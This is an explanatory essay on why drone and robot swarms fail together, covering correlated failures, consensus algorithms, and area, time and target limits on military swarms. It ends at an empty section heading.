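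In *A Unified Stochastic Mechanism Underlying Collective Behavior in Ants, Physical Systems*, Yin, Yu and colleagues (2025) removed both springs and communication. Each robot repeatedly picked a random direction and speed, with the typical speed depending on the local light. Together, the robots pushed an object towards a lamp. With few robots, the object's movement varied widely around zero. With more robots, it travelled further towards the light, though the runs with 1,200 robots were simulations.

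*Cross-link collective* (Ma, Chong and colleagues, *Science Robotics*, May 2026) describes modules that bend between a straight bar and a U shape. A single module moves about two centimetres in a ten-second cycle, but modules hooked together by strips of Velcro travel further. In trials on a gentle slope, 29 of 650 modules stopped working, mostly because of flat batteries or minor faults, and the groups carried them along or left them behind. These trials used real hardware, but a loss of about 4% is a much milder test than the simulated loss of 20%.

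Crowding was a bigger problem than breakdowns. On average, 0.9 modules stalled in groups of five, 3.4 in groups of ten and 7.7 in groups of twenty. A forecast based only on the groups of five would have been 3.6 stalled modules out of twenty, less than half the actual number, because the formula Np works only if each module's chance of stalling, p, stays the same as the group size, N, grows. In groups of ten, the number of stalled modules had a standard deviation of about 2.8 between runs, nearly twice the 1.5 expected if modules stalled independently, so the modules were probably getting in each other's way.

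## Shared failures and interactions between drones

The Velcro-linked modules varied from run to run almost twice as much as independent modules would have. A drone swarm can also vary more than it would with independent drones if one cause makes many of them fail, or if a failed drone disrupts its neighbours. Adding more drones may then do very little to steady the total.

### The variance of correlated drones

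For independent drones, the average of d₁d₂, the product of two drones' misses, was zero. It is positive if the drones tend to fail together. The correlation ρ measures it as a fraction of p(1 − p), the value it would reach if the two drones always finished or failed together:

average of d₁d₂ = ρp(1 − p)

Each pair contributes 2d₁d₂ to the squared miss, and N drones form N(N − 1)/2 pairs. If every pair has the same correlation, the pairs together add N(N − 1)ρp(1 − p) to the variance, so

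variance of the total = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

Even a correlation of 0.1 more than triples the standard deviation for a swarm of 100 drones. If each drone finishes with probability 0.9, learning that one has failed raises the probability that another has failed from 0.1 to 0.19. The 100 drones form 4,950 pairs, and their small contributions add up. The bracket comes to 10.9, so the variance rises from 9 to 98 and the standard deviation from 3 to about 10.

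Dividing N by the bracket gives the number of independent drones that would have the same relative spread:

effective number = N ÷ [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

With ρ = 0.1, watching 100 drones on one mission reveals about as much about their success rate as watching 9 independent drones. For 1,000 drones, the equivalent number of independent drones is 9.9. It can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 10 here, however many drones fly.

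| Drones | Relative spread, ρ = 0 | Relative spread, ρ = 0.01 | Relative spread, ρ = 0.1 | Effective number, ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19% | 19% | 21% | 2.5 |
| 25 | 6.7% | 7.4% | 12% | 7.4 |
| 100 | 3.3% | 4.7% | 11.0% | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.1% | 3.5% | 10.6% | 9.9 |

The spread is again the standard deviation divided by the expected number of successes. The correlation barely changes the spread for teams of three drones, because their totals already vary widely without it.

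Two swarms with the same ρ can differ greatly in how badly their worst missions go. Suppose each drone in a swarm of 100 finishes with probability 0.995 in good weather and 0.805 in bad weather, and each kind of weather occurs on half the missions. A second swarm of 100 has a software fault that grounds every drone on one mission in 91, and on all other missions each drone finishes independently with probability 0.91. Both swarms average 90 successes and have a ρ of 0.1. A commander who needs at least 60 drones to finish can rely on the first swarm, but the second will occasionally deliver none.

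With that fault, the bound of two in a billion that Hoeffding's inequality gave for 1,000 independent drones also no longer applies. The chance that no more than 80% of the drones finish is now at least one in 91 for a swarm of any size.

### Common-cause failures

In a common-cause failure, one fault or condition makes many units fail together. On 14 July 2023 an operator in Melbourne launched 500 identical drones for a light show over the harbour, and 427 of them ended up in the water. Each drone flew its own timed route and had no sensors for avoiding the others, so they were not a swarm in the sense used here. But they shared a wind limit of 15.6 knots, which the manufacturer set for all its drones.

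The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025) describes the loss of 427 drones at a show. A ten-drone hover test had gone well the evening before. The pilot had measured winds of up to 14 knots at ground level, but shortly after launch the drones met wind above their limit, and over the show area it was more than twice the limit. Fifteen seconds after the first drone took off, 45 were reporting errors. Drones drifted out of position and hit one another, and within one 20-second period the control computer lost contact with almost 400. Even if each drone had independently had a 50% chance of being lost, the chance of losing 427 or more would have been less than one in 10⁶⁰.

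Shared software and communications can have the same effect. In May 2025, as the US Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats, the boats rejected their inputs and went idle, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* The boats relied on the same autonomy software, Anduril's Lattice. The software seems the likely cause, but a fault in a shared command link could look the same to observers on shore.

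That August, a global outage of the Starlink satellite network cut communications with two dozen of the Navy's drone boats and left them adrift off California for almost an hour. Marine Link's *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon’s Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, also describes tests in April 2025 where Starlink struggled with the amount of data needed to control several vehicles at once. In those tests, the size of the group was part of the problem, and a forecast that multiplies one boat's failure rate by the number of boats would miss that effect.

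### Bad data and enemies who supply it

Holland Michel's *Known Unknowns* (2021), a UNIDIR study of data problems in military autonomous systems, argues that these systems need complete, relevant and accurate data that match the data used in development and testing. Such data are hard to obtain in war. Spazian and colleagues list the most common problems as incomplete, low-quality or false data, and differences between the data used in development and the data encountered in deployment.

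Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* illustrates the study with a camera trained in desert glare that misreads a headlight's reflection on a foggy morning, and an infrared sensor that mistakes a cluster of hot radiators for people. If 100 drones have identical sensors and software, every one that flies past the radiators may make the same error. Differences in position help somewhat, because a drone that sees the radiators from another angle may classify them correctly.

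Correlation between the drones' errors greatly changes how wrong attacks are spread across missions, even when the average is the same. The 100-drone swarm averages 0.1 wrong attacks per mission. If the drones err independently, about one mission in ten includes a wrong attack, nearly always just one. If they all err together, only one mission in a thousand includes any, but that mission has 100. Reporting only the average omits this difference.

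Errors can also spread from one system to another. Holland Michel described to Popular Science a hypothetical case in which a reconnaissance drone wrongly classifies an area as almost empty of civilians, and soldiers act on its assessment without time to check it. In a swarm, the drone could pass its assessment to other drones, which would then share the error even though their own sensors had not made it.

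An enemy has a strong incentive to look for such errors. Spoofing means feeding a system false data, and it can be cheap. According to Popular Science, researchers put tape on a 35 mph speed limit sign so that the 3 looked more like an 8, and a Tesla in self-driving mode accelerated towards 85. An enemy who discovers such a trick on one captured drone can try it on every drone with the same software. One jammer can also cut the radio links of all the drones within its range. The correlation therefore depends on the conditions a swarm faces, so engineers cannot rely on a single measurement of it. A swarm might have a ρ of 0.01 on a test range with no opponent and close to 1 against an opponent who has found a weakness the drones share.

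### Partly failed robots

A large group can be less reliable than a small one even without a shared cause of failure. Bjerknes and Winfield, in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, tested ten small wheeled robots that had to move together towards an infrared beacon. Each robot could detect whether the beacon's light reached it or other robots blocked it, but not which direction the beacon was in. Robots in the light kept slightly further from their neighbours than robots in the shade did, and this difference moved the whole group towards the beacon. The method needed at least five robots to work.

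The researchers then switched off some robots completely and disabled only the motors of others. The working robots steered around a robot that was completely off, as they would around any obstacle. A robot with dead motors and working signals did more harm, because the others still treated it as a member of the group and tried to stay close to it, which held the group back.

Bjerknes and Winfield measured how long the group took to get clear of the failed robots, averaging over ten runs for each condition:

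| Failure | Average time to get clear |
|---|---|
| None (time to pass a robot that causes no delay) | 328 seconds |
| One dead robot | 387 seconds |
| Two dead robots | 453 seconds |
| One robot with dead motors only | 879 seconds |
| Two robots with dead motors only | 1,279 seconds, and the group reached the beacon in only six of ten runs |

They used these results to model larger groups. For a group of N robots, the diameter is proportional to √N and the speed to 1/√N, so the time the group needs to leave a failed robot behind is proportional to N. Ten robots needed 879 seconds, so they estimated 87.9 seconds per robot. They also assumed that the group keeps working as long as at least 90% of its robots work, and that each robot runs for an average of eight hours before it fails.

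For 40 robots, getting clear takes about 59 minutes. Each robot has about an 11.5% chance of failing in that time, so the model predicts between four and five failures on average. The group can tolerate only four, so its reliability is about 0.5. A group of 20 has a reliability of about 0.9. Raising the average time to failure from 8 hours to 24 lets the group grow to 70 robots at the same reliability.

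The robots in this model fail independently, so ρ is zero. Reliability still falls as the swarm grows, because each failure delays the other robots and gives them more time to fail. The 90% threshold comes from experiments with only ten robots, and Bjerknes and Winfield acknowledge that it may not hold for larger groups, so the figure of 40 is rough. Their more general point seems solid, because a single counterexample is enough to show that researchers can't assume, as they often do, that swarms are robust and scale up well by default.

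The finding applies most directly to what Bjerknes and Winfield call team work, where the result depends on robots interacting. If each drone searches its own strip, a drone that stops in mid-air may do no harm to the others, but it may also get in their way. The Japan Times (2025) reports that in a US Navy test, one drone boat stalled and another smashed into its side and vaulted over its deck.

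### Crowds and gaps in a flock

Units that all work perfectly can still be unevenly spread. Physicists study this with the Vicsek model, a simple flocking model from 1995. Every particle moves at the same constant speed. At each step, it turns to the average direction of all the particles within a fixed distance, plus a random error. If the errors are small enough, the particles end up moving in roughly the same direction, although the rules don't favour any direction.

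*The Physics of the Vicsek Model* (Ginelli, 2015) explains how to measure the unevenness. The method is to count the particles in a box inside the flock at many different times, then calculate the average number n and the standard deviation. Repeating this with larger boxes shows how the deviation grows with n. It grows as n^0.5 for independent particles, but as about n^0.8 in the flock. *Quantitative Assessment of the Toner and Tu Theory of Polar Flocks* (Mahault, Ginelli and Chaté, 2019) reports simulations with up to a few billion particles. The variance grew as n^1.67 in two dimensions and n^1.59 in three, so the standard deviation grew as about n^0.83 and n^0.80.

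Suppose a box holds 100 particles on average, with a standard deviation of 10, whether the particles are independent or form a two-dimensional flock. For a box that holds 10,000 on average, the standard deviation is 100 if the particles are independent but about 470 in the flock. Averaging therefore still reduces the relative spread in a flock, but much more slowly, from 10% to about 4.7% rather than to 1%.

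A large flock does not break up into independent parts. According to Ginelli, the distance over which particles deviate together grows with the size of the flock. *Deciphering long-range order in active matter* (2023) traces this effect to the freedom to move in any direction. Since the rules favour no heading, a slight turn can spread a long way, and particles with slightly different headings drift together in some places and apart in others. Fluctuations are normal in a related model that allows only a fixed set of directions.

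The effect also occurs in physical experiments. *Vibrated polar disks* (2012) measured variance exponents of 1.40 and 1.44 for real discs, or about 0.7 for the standard deviation. In the simulations of *Collective motion of energy depot active disks* (2024), the exponent for the standard deviation ranged from about 0.5 to almost 1, depending on how strongly the discs propelled themselves.

The number of particles in the Vicsek model is fixed, so this uncertainty is only about where they are. A commander might know that 100 drones are in the air but badly misjudge how many are over a particular village. A swarm that relies on flocking alone might bunch up like this, although the precise exponents come from groups far larger than any real swarm. Drones that are assigned strips or programmed to stay evenly spaced probably would not.

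### Kaneko's chaotic units

In 1990 the physicist Kunihiko Kaneko found that averaging can fail even when the units seem to have nothing to do with one another. Each unit in Kaneko's model holds a number x. At every step it computes a new number, mostly from its own x and partly from the average of the whole group:

new x = (1 − ε)f(x) + ε × (average of f(x) over all units), with f(x) = 1 − ax²

The coupling strength ε sets how much the group average affects each unit. For many values of a, the rule is chaotic, so two units that start with nearly the same x soon have quite different values, and the units look unsynchronised. In the simulations, the variance of the group average fell only until the group reached a certain size, although for unsynchronised units it would be expected to keep falling as 1/N.

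Kaneko later gave an explanation in *Remarks on the mean field dynamics of networks of chaotic elements*. If the group average shifts slightly, every unit receives the same shift, and their combined response shifts the average again. If the second shift is larger than the first, the deviation grows. With another chaotic rule, the tent map, the second shift can be smaller, and the variance then falls as 1/N in the usual way.

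Such a correlation would be very hard to find by comparing drones. With ρ = 0.001, learning that one drone has failed raises the probability that another has failed only from 0.1 to 0.1009. Yet this correlation limits the effective number of independent drones to 1,000, however large the swarm is.

Kaneko also found that adding enough random noise to the units restored the 1/N law, so making each unit less predictable made the group more predictable. Real drones have noisy sensors and fly in turbulent air, so they may well avoid this problem if the noise differs from drone to drone. A shared software fault is probably a much bigger problem.

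### Mixing designs

One remedy is to build the swarm from different kinds of drone. Suppose half of the 100 drones run one program and half run another, with ρ = 0.1 between drones running the same program and 0 between drones running different ones. Each drone is then correlated with 49 others instead of 99, so the bracket falls from 10.9 to 5.9. The effective number rises from 9 to 17, and the standard deviation drops from about 10 to 7.3. Splitting the drones evenly among ten programs would raise the effective number to 53.

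These gains depend on the kinds having nothing in common. If weather and a shared satellite link leave a correlation of 0.05 between the two halves, the effective number is only 12. Different programs can also make the same mistakes if two companies train their software on the same images.

Using different designs does little to prevent harmful interactions. The two boats that collided in the Navy's test came from rival manufacturers, Saronic and BlackSea. In Kaneko's model, making the units different reduced the variance of the group average at first, but the variance returned to its original level as the group grew. Kaneko could not explain why. Each additional design also needs testing. Spazian and colleagues warn that redundancy can make a system more complex and can weaken human oversight, because operators may trust it too much.

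### Isolating faulty drones

Bjerknes and Winfield recommend something like an immune system, in which robots detect faulty neighbours and stop them from doing harm. They cite an earlier experiment in which robots found and physically removed failed companions. Millard (2016), in *Exogenous Fault Detection in Swarm Robotic Systems*, also argues that adding robots cannot solve the problems caused by partly failed ones, and that swarms need an active way to deal with them. However, the faulty robots that do the most damage are those that still signal normally, which makes them hard to recognise as faulty. The same difficulty arises when a faulty drone votes in a consensus process.

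Swarms can also resolve gradual faults before they hinder the group. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) applies this approach, called predictive maintenance, to robot swarms. In almost all the cases tested, predictive maintenance did as well as or better than waiting for robots to fail. It suits worn motors and ageing batteries, but it gives no warning of a sudden jamming attack.

Isolation works best when faults are rare and separate. If drones identify a faulty neighbour by its odd behaviour, they will detect one drone that misreads its position but not 100 that misread it in the same way. The safety response can also cause many drones to fail together. In Melbourne, the pilot ordered the drones to hold position and tried to bring back the worst affected one by one. The ATSB found that automatic failsafe modes then led most of the drones to descend over water.

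### Estimating the correlation from tests

Engineers can estimate ρ by flying the whole swarm repeatedly and comparing the variance of the totals, V, with the variance they would expect from independent drones:

ρ ≈ (V ÷ [Np(1 − p)] − 1) ÷ (N − 1)

For the stalled modules in the Velcro-linked groups of ten, this gives a ρ of about 0.28.

The estimate reflects only the causes that took effect during the tests. If engineers fly 30 missions with the swarm whose software fault grounds every drone on one mission in 91, there is a 72% chance that the fault never appears. They would then see totals close to 91 with very little scatter and conclude that ρ is about zero, when it is 0.1. They would need about 270 missions for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once.

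Testers can shorten the wait by causing shared failures on purpose, for example by jamming every radio or sending every drone the same false position. This shows how many drones a given cause would bring down, but not how often the cause will occur in combat, and the testers must think of the cause beforehand. If Holland Michel is right that nobody can anticipate some of the failures that conflict brings, a low measured ρ is good evidence about the conditions tested but rather weak evidence about other conditions that an enemy creates.

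## Feedback that steers a swarm to a known result

With feedback, drones measure how far they are from a target state and act to close the gap. If a gust blows a drone out of formation, the drone steers back, so we can predict that the formation will hold without predicting the gust. Averaging over independent drones, by contrast, leaves each drone's error uncorrected and relies on the errors partly cancelling.

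### Gossip averaging

Suppose four drones estimate the wind speed at 2, 4, 6 and 12 metres per second. In what engineers call randomized gossip, a random pair of drones exchanges estimates at each step, and both replace their own estimate with the pair's mean.

If the drones with 2 and 12 meet first, the values become 7, 4, 6 and 7. If the drones with 6 and 12 meet first, they become 2, 4, 9 and 9, and the estimate that started at 6 has moved away from the final answer. Nobody can predict the path of any drone's estimate, but all four approach 6.

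This happens because a meeting between drones with values a and b leaves their sum unchanged:

(a + b)/2 + (a + b)/2 = a + b

The four values therefore always add up to 24, so if they become equal, each must be 6. They become nearly equal because each meeting between two different values, a and b, reduces the sum of the squared gaps from 6 by (a − b)²/2. That sum starts at 16 + 4 + 0 + 36 = 56. If every pair is equally likely to meet, it falls by a third per step on average. After 20 steps its expected value is about 0.017, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.065 in each estimate.

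*Randomized Gossip Algorithms* (Boyd, Ghosh and colleagues, 2006) proves that this works in much larger networks where units contact only their neighbours. The proof requires a connected network, in which a chain of links joins every unit to every other. Each pair must be picked at random, independently of earlier steps and with the same probabilities at every step, and both units must take the mean of their values. The proof also excludes networks that divide into two groups with links only between the groups. This exclusion is a technical convenience, since two units linked only to each other form such a network and still agree after one meeting.

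The requirement that both drones update matters more in practice. Suppose the drone with 2 receives the value 12 and moves to 7, but its message gets lost and the other drone stays at 12. The sum is now 29, and the drones will agree on 7.25 if nothing else goes wrong. *Randomized Gossip Algorithm with Unreliable Communication* (2012) also relies on a preserved sum in its proof of convergence.

In a swarm of 100 drones where any two can meet, about 680 meetings, or 14 per drone, reduce the expected total of squared gaps a thousandfold. Short-range radios make this slower, and choosing partners cleverly may not help much. In the wireless network model that Boyd and colleagues studied, the best possible scheme took the same order of time as a simple random one.

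Someone who doesn't know the starting values can forecast that the drones will agree, but not which value they will agree on. That value can also be wrong. If all four sensors read 3 metres per second too high, gossip will preserve the error.

### One drone that never updates

Now suppose the drone with 12 has a software fault, so it keeps sending 12 and never changes its own value. Any drone that meets it moves its own value halfway to 12. The other three started with an average of 4. After 20 meetings their expected average is about 10.6, and after 50 it is about 11.9.

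Adding drones only delays the swarm's drift towards the faulty drone's value. In a swarm of 100, the other 99 would need about 22,800 meetings to close 90% of the distance to that value, but they would agree closely with one another long before then. An operator who monitored only how well the drones agreed might not notice that the whole group was moving towards the wrong value.

*Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) analyses a remedy for a related method, in which every unit receives values from all its neighbours at each step. The designer chooses F, the maximum number of faulty units to allow for. Each unit discards the F highest values above its own and the F lowest below it, or every value on a side that has fewer than F. It then averages the remaining values with its own.

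With F = 1 and all four drones in contact, the three working drones discard the 12 every time. Their values go from 2, 4 and 6 to 4, 5 and 5, and then settle at 5. The average starting value was 6 for all four drones and 4 for the three working ones, so the result matches neither. The method does not conserve the sum of the values, but it guarantees that the working drones stay within the range of their three starting values.

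A faulty unit can still determine where in that range the others agree. In a simulation with 14 units, LeBlanc and colleagues let the best-connected one misbehave. Under ordinary averaging, it pushed the others outside their starting range. When the other units discarded extreme values, they stayed within the range and agreed, but the faulty unit could have steered them to any value in it by starting at that value and staying there. Keeping the units within the range therefore gives little protection if the range includes dangerous altitudes.

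The number of faulty units that the method tolerates depends on which units receive values from which others. LeBlanc and colleagues prove that the method works with up to F faulty units, each sending the same value to all its neighbours, if and only if the network meets a condition on every two groups with no unit in common. Either every unit in one of the groups receives values from at least F + 1 units outside its own group, or at least F + 1 units in the two groups combined do.

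A swarm of 100 drones can tolerate up to 49 faulty ones if all the drones can receive one another's values. The limit drops to 33 if a faulty drone can send different values to different neighbours. Sparse networks tolerate far fewer, because each drone must receive values from at least 2F others for the swarm to tolerate F faulty drones.

Even a well-connected network can fail the test. LeBlanc and colleagues give an example with two groups of four units, where each unit is linked to everyone in its own group and to two units in the other. If each group starts at a different value and F is 2, every unit discards the two values it receives from the other group, so the groups never agree even though no unit is faulty.

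Drones' links change as they move, but this need not prevent agreement. When LeBlanc and colleagues removed about half the links in nine steps out of ten, the units still agreed, though more slowly. A harder problem is that designers have to guess F in advance, and *Competition-Based Resilience in Distributed Quadratic Optimization* (2022) calls checking a large network computationally prohibitive. The method also does little against common-cause failures, because when most drones share an error, the correct values look extreme.

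### A thousand robots forming a shape

In 2014, engineers at Harvard University used feedback to make 1,024 small robots assemble into shapes on a flat surface. Each robot, called a Kilobot, uses two vibrating motors to slide and cannot travel far precisely. It exchanges infrared messages with robots up to 10 centimetres away and can estimate their distance, but not their direction.

The robots began in a packed group, all with the same program and the same picture of the target shape. The engineers placed four "seed" robots beside the group to mark where the shape should start. The seeds sent out a number that each robot raised by one before passing it on, so every robot had a rough measure of its distance from the seeds. A robot compared its number with its neighbours' to tell whether it was on the outer edge and free to move. Only a random selection of the robots on the edge set off at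 a time, which reduced jams. They crept around the group to the seeds.

There, each robot calculated its position from its distances to at least three stationary robots that already had positions. It compared that position with the picture to determine whether it was inside the shape. Once inside, it kept moving until it was about to leave the shape again or came up beside a stationary robot with the same number. It then stopped, and later arrivals could use it as a reference point, so the shape grew in layers.

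The full swarm formed two shapes, each in about 12 hours. Eleven trials with smaller groups also succeeded, and nobody had to recharge or reprogram a robot during any of them. Even with thirteen successes and no failures, the true failure rate could be as high as about one in five, at 95% confidence. In ten of the trials, about 100 robots formed the same rectangle with similar accuracy each time, but they packed into it in quite different patterns. An observer could have predicted the rectangle but not each robot's final position.

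The engineers had proved that the program would form the shape if the robots behaved ideally, but real robots sometimes stalled or got pushed aside. A stalled robot could block the robots behind it, and a pushed robot would keep broadcasting a wrong position. Neither could detect its fault alone, but both faults changed the distances between neighbours in recognisable ways. A stalled robot could then restart its motors or signal the others to go around it, and a pushed robot could recalculate its position. According to the engineers, the experiments could not have run at this scale without such checks.

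The engineers used a camera to record each robot's actual position and compared it with the position the robot had calculated. The two matched well but not perfectly. Some shapes had small gaps or were warped, probably because each robot calculated its position from robots that had arrived earlier and inherited their errors.

Three drones in *Swarming Without an Anchor (SWA)* (2025) made a much larger error of this kind. They were hovering with satellite navigation when the researchers switched it off on all three at once to imitate jamming. From then on, each drone could measure only where the others were relative to itself. Feedback from these measurements kept the drones in formation without collisions, but it could not correct their position over the ground, and the formation drifted 100 metres downwind at up to 7 metres per second. A forecast that the drones would hold their formation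 would have been right, but it would not have predicted where the formation went.

### Reassigning tasks after losses

Feedback can also help a swarm make up for lost drones. *Beehive-Inspired Information Gathering with a Swarm of Autonomous Drones* describes a 2019 outdoor flight test in which researchers landed one drone mid-mission to imitate a crash. When it failed to return within a preset time, software on the base station declared it broken. Two other drones then took over its part of the area and covered all its points. The test involved only one loss in one flight, and the drones depended on a central station to detect it.

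More recent work gives that job to the drones. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026) describes a design for search swarms in which each drone sends out a regular "heartbeat" signal. If a drone's heartbeats stop, the others remove it from the list and divide up its search area. *Visibility-Aware Cooperative Tracking with Decentralized LiDAR-Based Aerial Swarms* (2025) reports live flights in which a group of up to four drones followed a target and never lost it, even as drones joined and left.

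Researchers have mostly studied heavy losses in simulation. *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims* (2026) simulates drones forming a picture in which some places matter more than others, then destroys a random share of the drones without telling the rest. The survivors stop receiving the dead drones' claims to their places, wait for the old claims to fade, and move up into the more important gaps. After losing half its drones, the swarm recovered 90% of the high-priority picture in 96% of runs. After losing three quarters, it did so in 71% of runs, compared with 88% for a rival method based on auctions. When half the drones were lost and the survivors never moved up, the picture showed only the places they already held.

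In the 100-drone search, reassigning the strips of failed drones means the search finishes late instead of leaving gaps. Suppose ten drones drop out after 15 of the 30 minutes. If no other drones take over their strips, 5% of the area goes unsearched. If the other 90 share the work, they finish about 1.7 minutes late, ignoring the time they need to reach the new strips. Reassignment can prevent gaps only while the remaining drones have spare capacity. If 50 drones drop out, the rest would need until minute 45 to finish, and if their batteries last 40 minutes, about 8% of the area goes unsearched.

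Reassignment also depends on correctly detecting which drones are lost. A drone with a broken camera may keep sending heartbeats, so its strip goes unsearched. Jamming could block every heartbeat at once, and each drone might then treat all the others as lost and try to search the whole area.

### The chess argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) argues more generally that we can predict a result without predicting the steps that lead to it. Yudkowsky cannot predict Garry Kasparov's chess moves, and would guess the same moves for him as for an ordinary grandmaster. His belief that Kasparov is the better player still has content, because it lets him predict that the game will end in one of the vast number of positions that count as wins for Kasparov. Similarly, a visitor whose friend is driving them to the airport can't predict the turns but can confidently predict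 that they will arrive.

A commenter named Richard replied that this isn't strange, because every control system works that way. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the room's temperature without knowing when the heating will come on. The reply seems right, and it makes the argument easier to apply to swarms, since a swarm doesn't have to be intelligent for the argument to work. The drones in the gossip example reach 6 even though none is programmed to aim for it.

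The argument does require knowing the goal. Chess players agree on what counts as winning, but a swarm pursues whatever goal its designers wrote or trained into it. If they rewarded only the area covered per minute, being sure that the swarm will succeed is not a reason to think the people underneath it are safe.

Competence also has to fit the place. Yudkowsky points out that the visitor must trust the driver to know the city, and a swarm must likewise be suited to the place where it flies.

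The chess forecast also depends on the opponent. "Kasparov will win" is a good prediction when he plays someone weaker, but a poor one when he plays an equal. A thermostat only has to counteract the weather, but a military swarm has to overcome people who are trying to make it fail and who may have a swarm of their own. If each side predicts that it will win because its swarm is competent, at least one of them is wrong.

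Even a swarm that meets all these conditions can reach its goal in ways its operators would not accept. The visitor can be sure of catching the flight without knowing whether the driver will speed past a school. Likewise, a commander may be right that a swarm will find and stop a convoy without knowing whether it will do so on an empty road or in a market. Feedback towards the goal won't steer the swarm away from the market unless the goal itself distinguishes the two, so a commander who cares about the difference needs fixed limits on where the swarm may go and what it may do there.

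## Limits on where, when and how a swarm may act

In October 2016 three US Navy fighter jets released 103 Perdix drones over China Lake, a military test range in California. The *Perdix Fact Sheet*, from the Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office, which ran the project, lists each drone's weight as 290 grams and its flight time as at least 20 minutes. Will Roper, who oversaw the project, recalls in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Looming Swarm* (2019) that he struggled to find a test range because planners wanted flight plans and he could offer them only a box of airspace.

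The planners knew from the box where the drones would not be. At 60 knots in still air, a Perdix can travel 37 kilometres in 20 minutes, so it could end up anywhere in a circle of about 4,300 square kilometres. Confining the drones to a 5-by-5-kilometre box would rule out more than 99% of that circle without anyone needing to know what any drone was going to do.

### Predicting by exclusion

Ruling out an outcome counts as a prediction, because a single drone outside the box would prove it wrong. It is weaker than a flight plan, though. A flight plan that puts drone 37 over the north field at noon also rules out the school, but if we know only that the drone won't be over the school, it could be anywhere else.

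A weaker prediction also requires less knowledge. The planner does not need to know what each drone will sense or how its neighbours will move, as long as nothing the drone senses or receives can make it cross the boundary.

Engineers can rule out some outcomes even when they only partly understand a swarm. Suppose eight models of a learned controller fit the test records. In some models the drones gather at the north bridge and in others at the south bridge, but in none do they cross the river. If one of the eight models is correct, the engineers can rule out a crossing, though they can't say which bridge the drones will go to.

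How useful a limit on a swarm is depends on who cares about the outcomes it rules out. Villagers might only want to know that the swarm will not attack within a kilometre of their village, and a limit that rules out attacks on 99% of the map does not help them if they live in the remaining 1%.

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that because the user of an autonomous weapon doesn't choose each target, the user must judge beforehand whether every possible strike would be lawful, across the whole area and period of use. The ICRC considers this feasible only if strict constraints reduce the number of possible outcomes. It also doubts that a commander could anticipate the effects of a complex swarm from probabilities alone. Limits partly answer that objection because a guarantee that no drone will leave a set area covers every mission, not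 just the average one, though the guarantee depends on how reliably the drones are confined.

### Area and duration

An area limit usually relies on software that compares a drone's estimated position with a stored boundary and turns the drone back at that boundary. A 2020 study by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, and the ICRC lists other methods. Users can fix a weapon in place or steer it by remote control, and designers can add a fail-safe that makes it stop, return or destroy itself if it leaves the area. Even if every drone stays inside the area, a bomb released near the edge may throw fragments outside it.

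The software check works only if the drone's estimate of its position is accurate. Militarnyi's *From the Baltic to the Black Sea* (2026) reports that Russian jamming and false satellite signals from Kaliningrad have affected the flight paths of Ukrainian attack drones. Livingstone's *How Russia is turning Ukraine’s drones against NATO* (2026) describes how, according to Lithuania, Russia steers Ukrainian drones into NATO territory.

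If false signals shift a drone's estimated position 3 kilometres to the west, a drone 2 kilometres beyond the eastern boundary will calculate that it is 1 kilometre inside. In effect, the box moves 3 kilometres east for every drone that receives the signals. The fail-safe won't help, because it uses the same estimate.

Jamming is easier to handle, because a drone can usually detect that it has lost its position and land, though it may drift on the way down. The three drones that lost satellite navigation in the earlier test drifted at up to 7 metres per second. To allow for a minute of drift at that speed, designers would have to keep the drones 420 metres from every edge, leaving about 69% of a 5-by-5-kilometre box. If drones land when jammed, the enemy can also stop the attack easily, so a commander might be tempted to switch the fail-safe off.

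A time limit is easier to enforce because a timer on board each drone needs no radio link, whereas an enemy can jam a command to shut down. The battery also limits flight time, which makes it a useful backup, but the designer needs to know the longest a drone could fly, and the Perdix fact sheet gives only a minimum. A drone that lands on schedule with its warhead intact may still be dangerous to whoever finds it.

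SIPRI notes that a weapon generally becomes less predictable the longer it operates, because its surroundings change. A short mission reduces this problem but does not eliminate it, since a bus can drive into the area two minutes after launch.

Neither limit restricts the movements of civilians. Armed forces can declare exclusion zones for ships and aircraft, or put up barriers and warnings on land. Armies fenced and marked minefields in this way for decades, but SIPRI concludes that these measures ultimately failed to reduce the risk to civilians. A 1997 treaty banned anti-personnel mines.

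### Target types and number of attacks

A target limit allows drones to attack only objects that match a stored profile, such as a certain shape, heat pattern or radar signal. Because the limit depends on what the sensors measure, it does not ensure that drones attack only enemy forces.

The software may misidentify an object. Suppose it correctly identifies 95% of military trucks and mistakes 1% of civilian trucks for military ones. If the area contains 10 military and 200 civilian trucks, and the drones examine each truck once and attack every match, they will attack 9.5 military trucks and 2 civilian ones on average, so about 17% of the attacks will be on civilian trucks. On a market day with 1,000 civilian trucks and the same 10 military ones, the same software will lead to about 51% of the attacks being on civilian trucks.

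A weapon can also recognize an object correctly and still be wrong to attack it. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon meant for utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over. Similar trucks full of fleeing civilians could easily trigger it. A truck that is a lawful target in the morning can also become a protected civilian vehicle by the afternoon. A target profile for a type of military submarine is much safer, because a merchant ship is less likely to match it and the submarine remains a military object wherever it goes.

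A cap on the number of attacks limits how bad a mission can get even if recognition fails completely. Suppose each of the 100 drones in the running example carries one bomb, but the swarm may make only six attacks. If the drones all err together on one mission in a thousand, the cap reduces the number of wrong attacks on that mission from 100 to six, and the average from 0.1 per mission to 0.006. The cap makes little difference if the drones err independently, because wrong attacks then nearly always come one at a time.

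The main weakness of a six-attack limit is that the drones can lose count. If they keep a shared tally by radio and jamming splits the swarm in two, each half may make six attacks, for a total of 12. If jamming isolates every drone, each counts only its own attacks, and all 100 could drop their bombs without any of them detecting that the limit had been exceeded. Loading only six bombs is much more reliable, but if the six drones carrying them are lost, no other drone can attack in their place.

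A cap on the number of attacks does not cap casualties, because one bomb on a fuel truck beside a clinic could do more harm than six in open fields.

### A library of permitted behaviours

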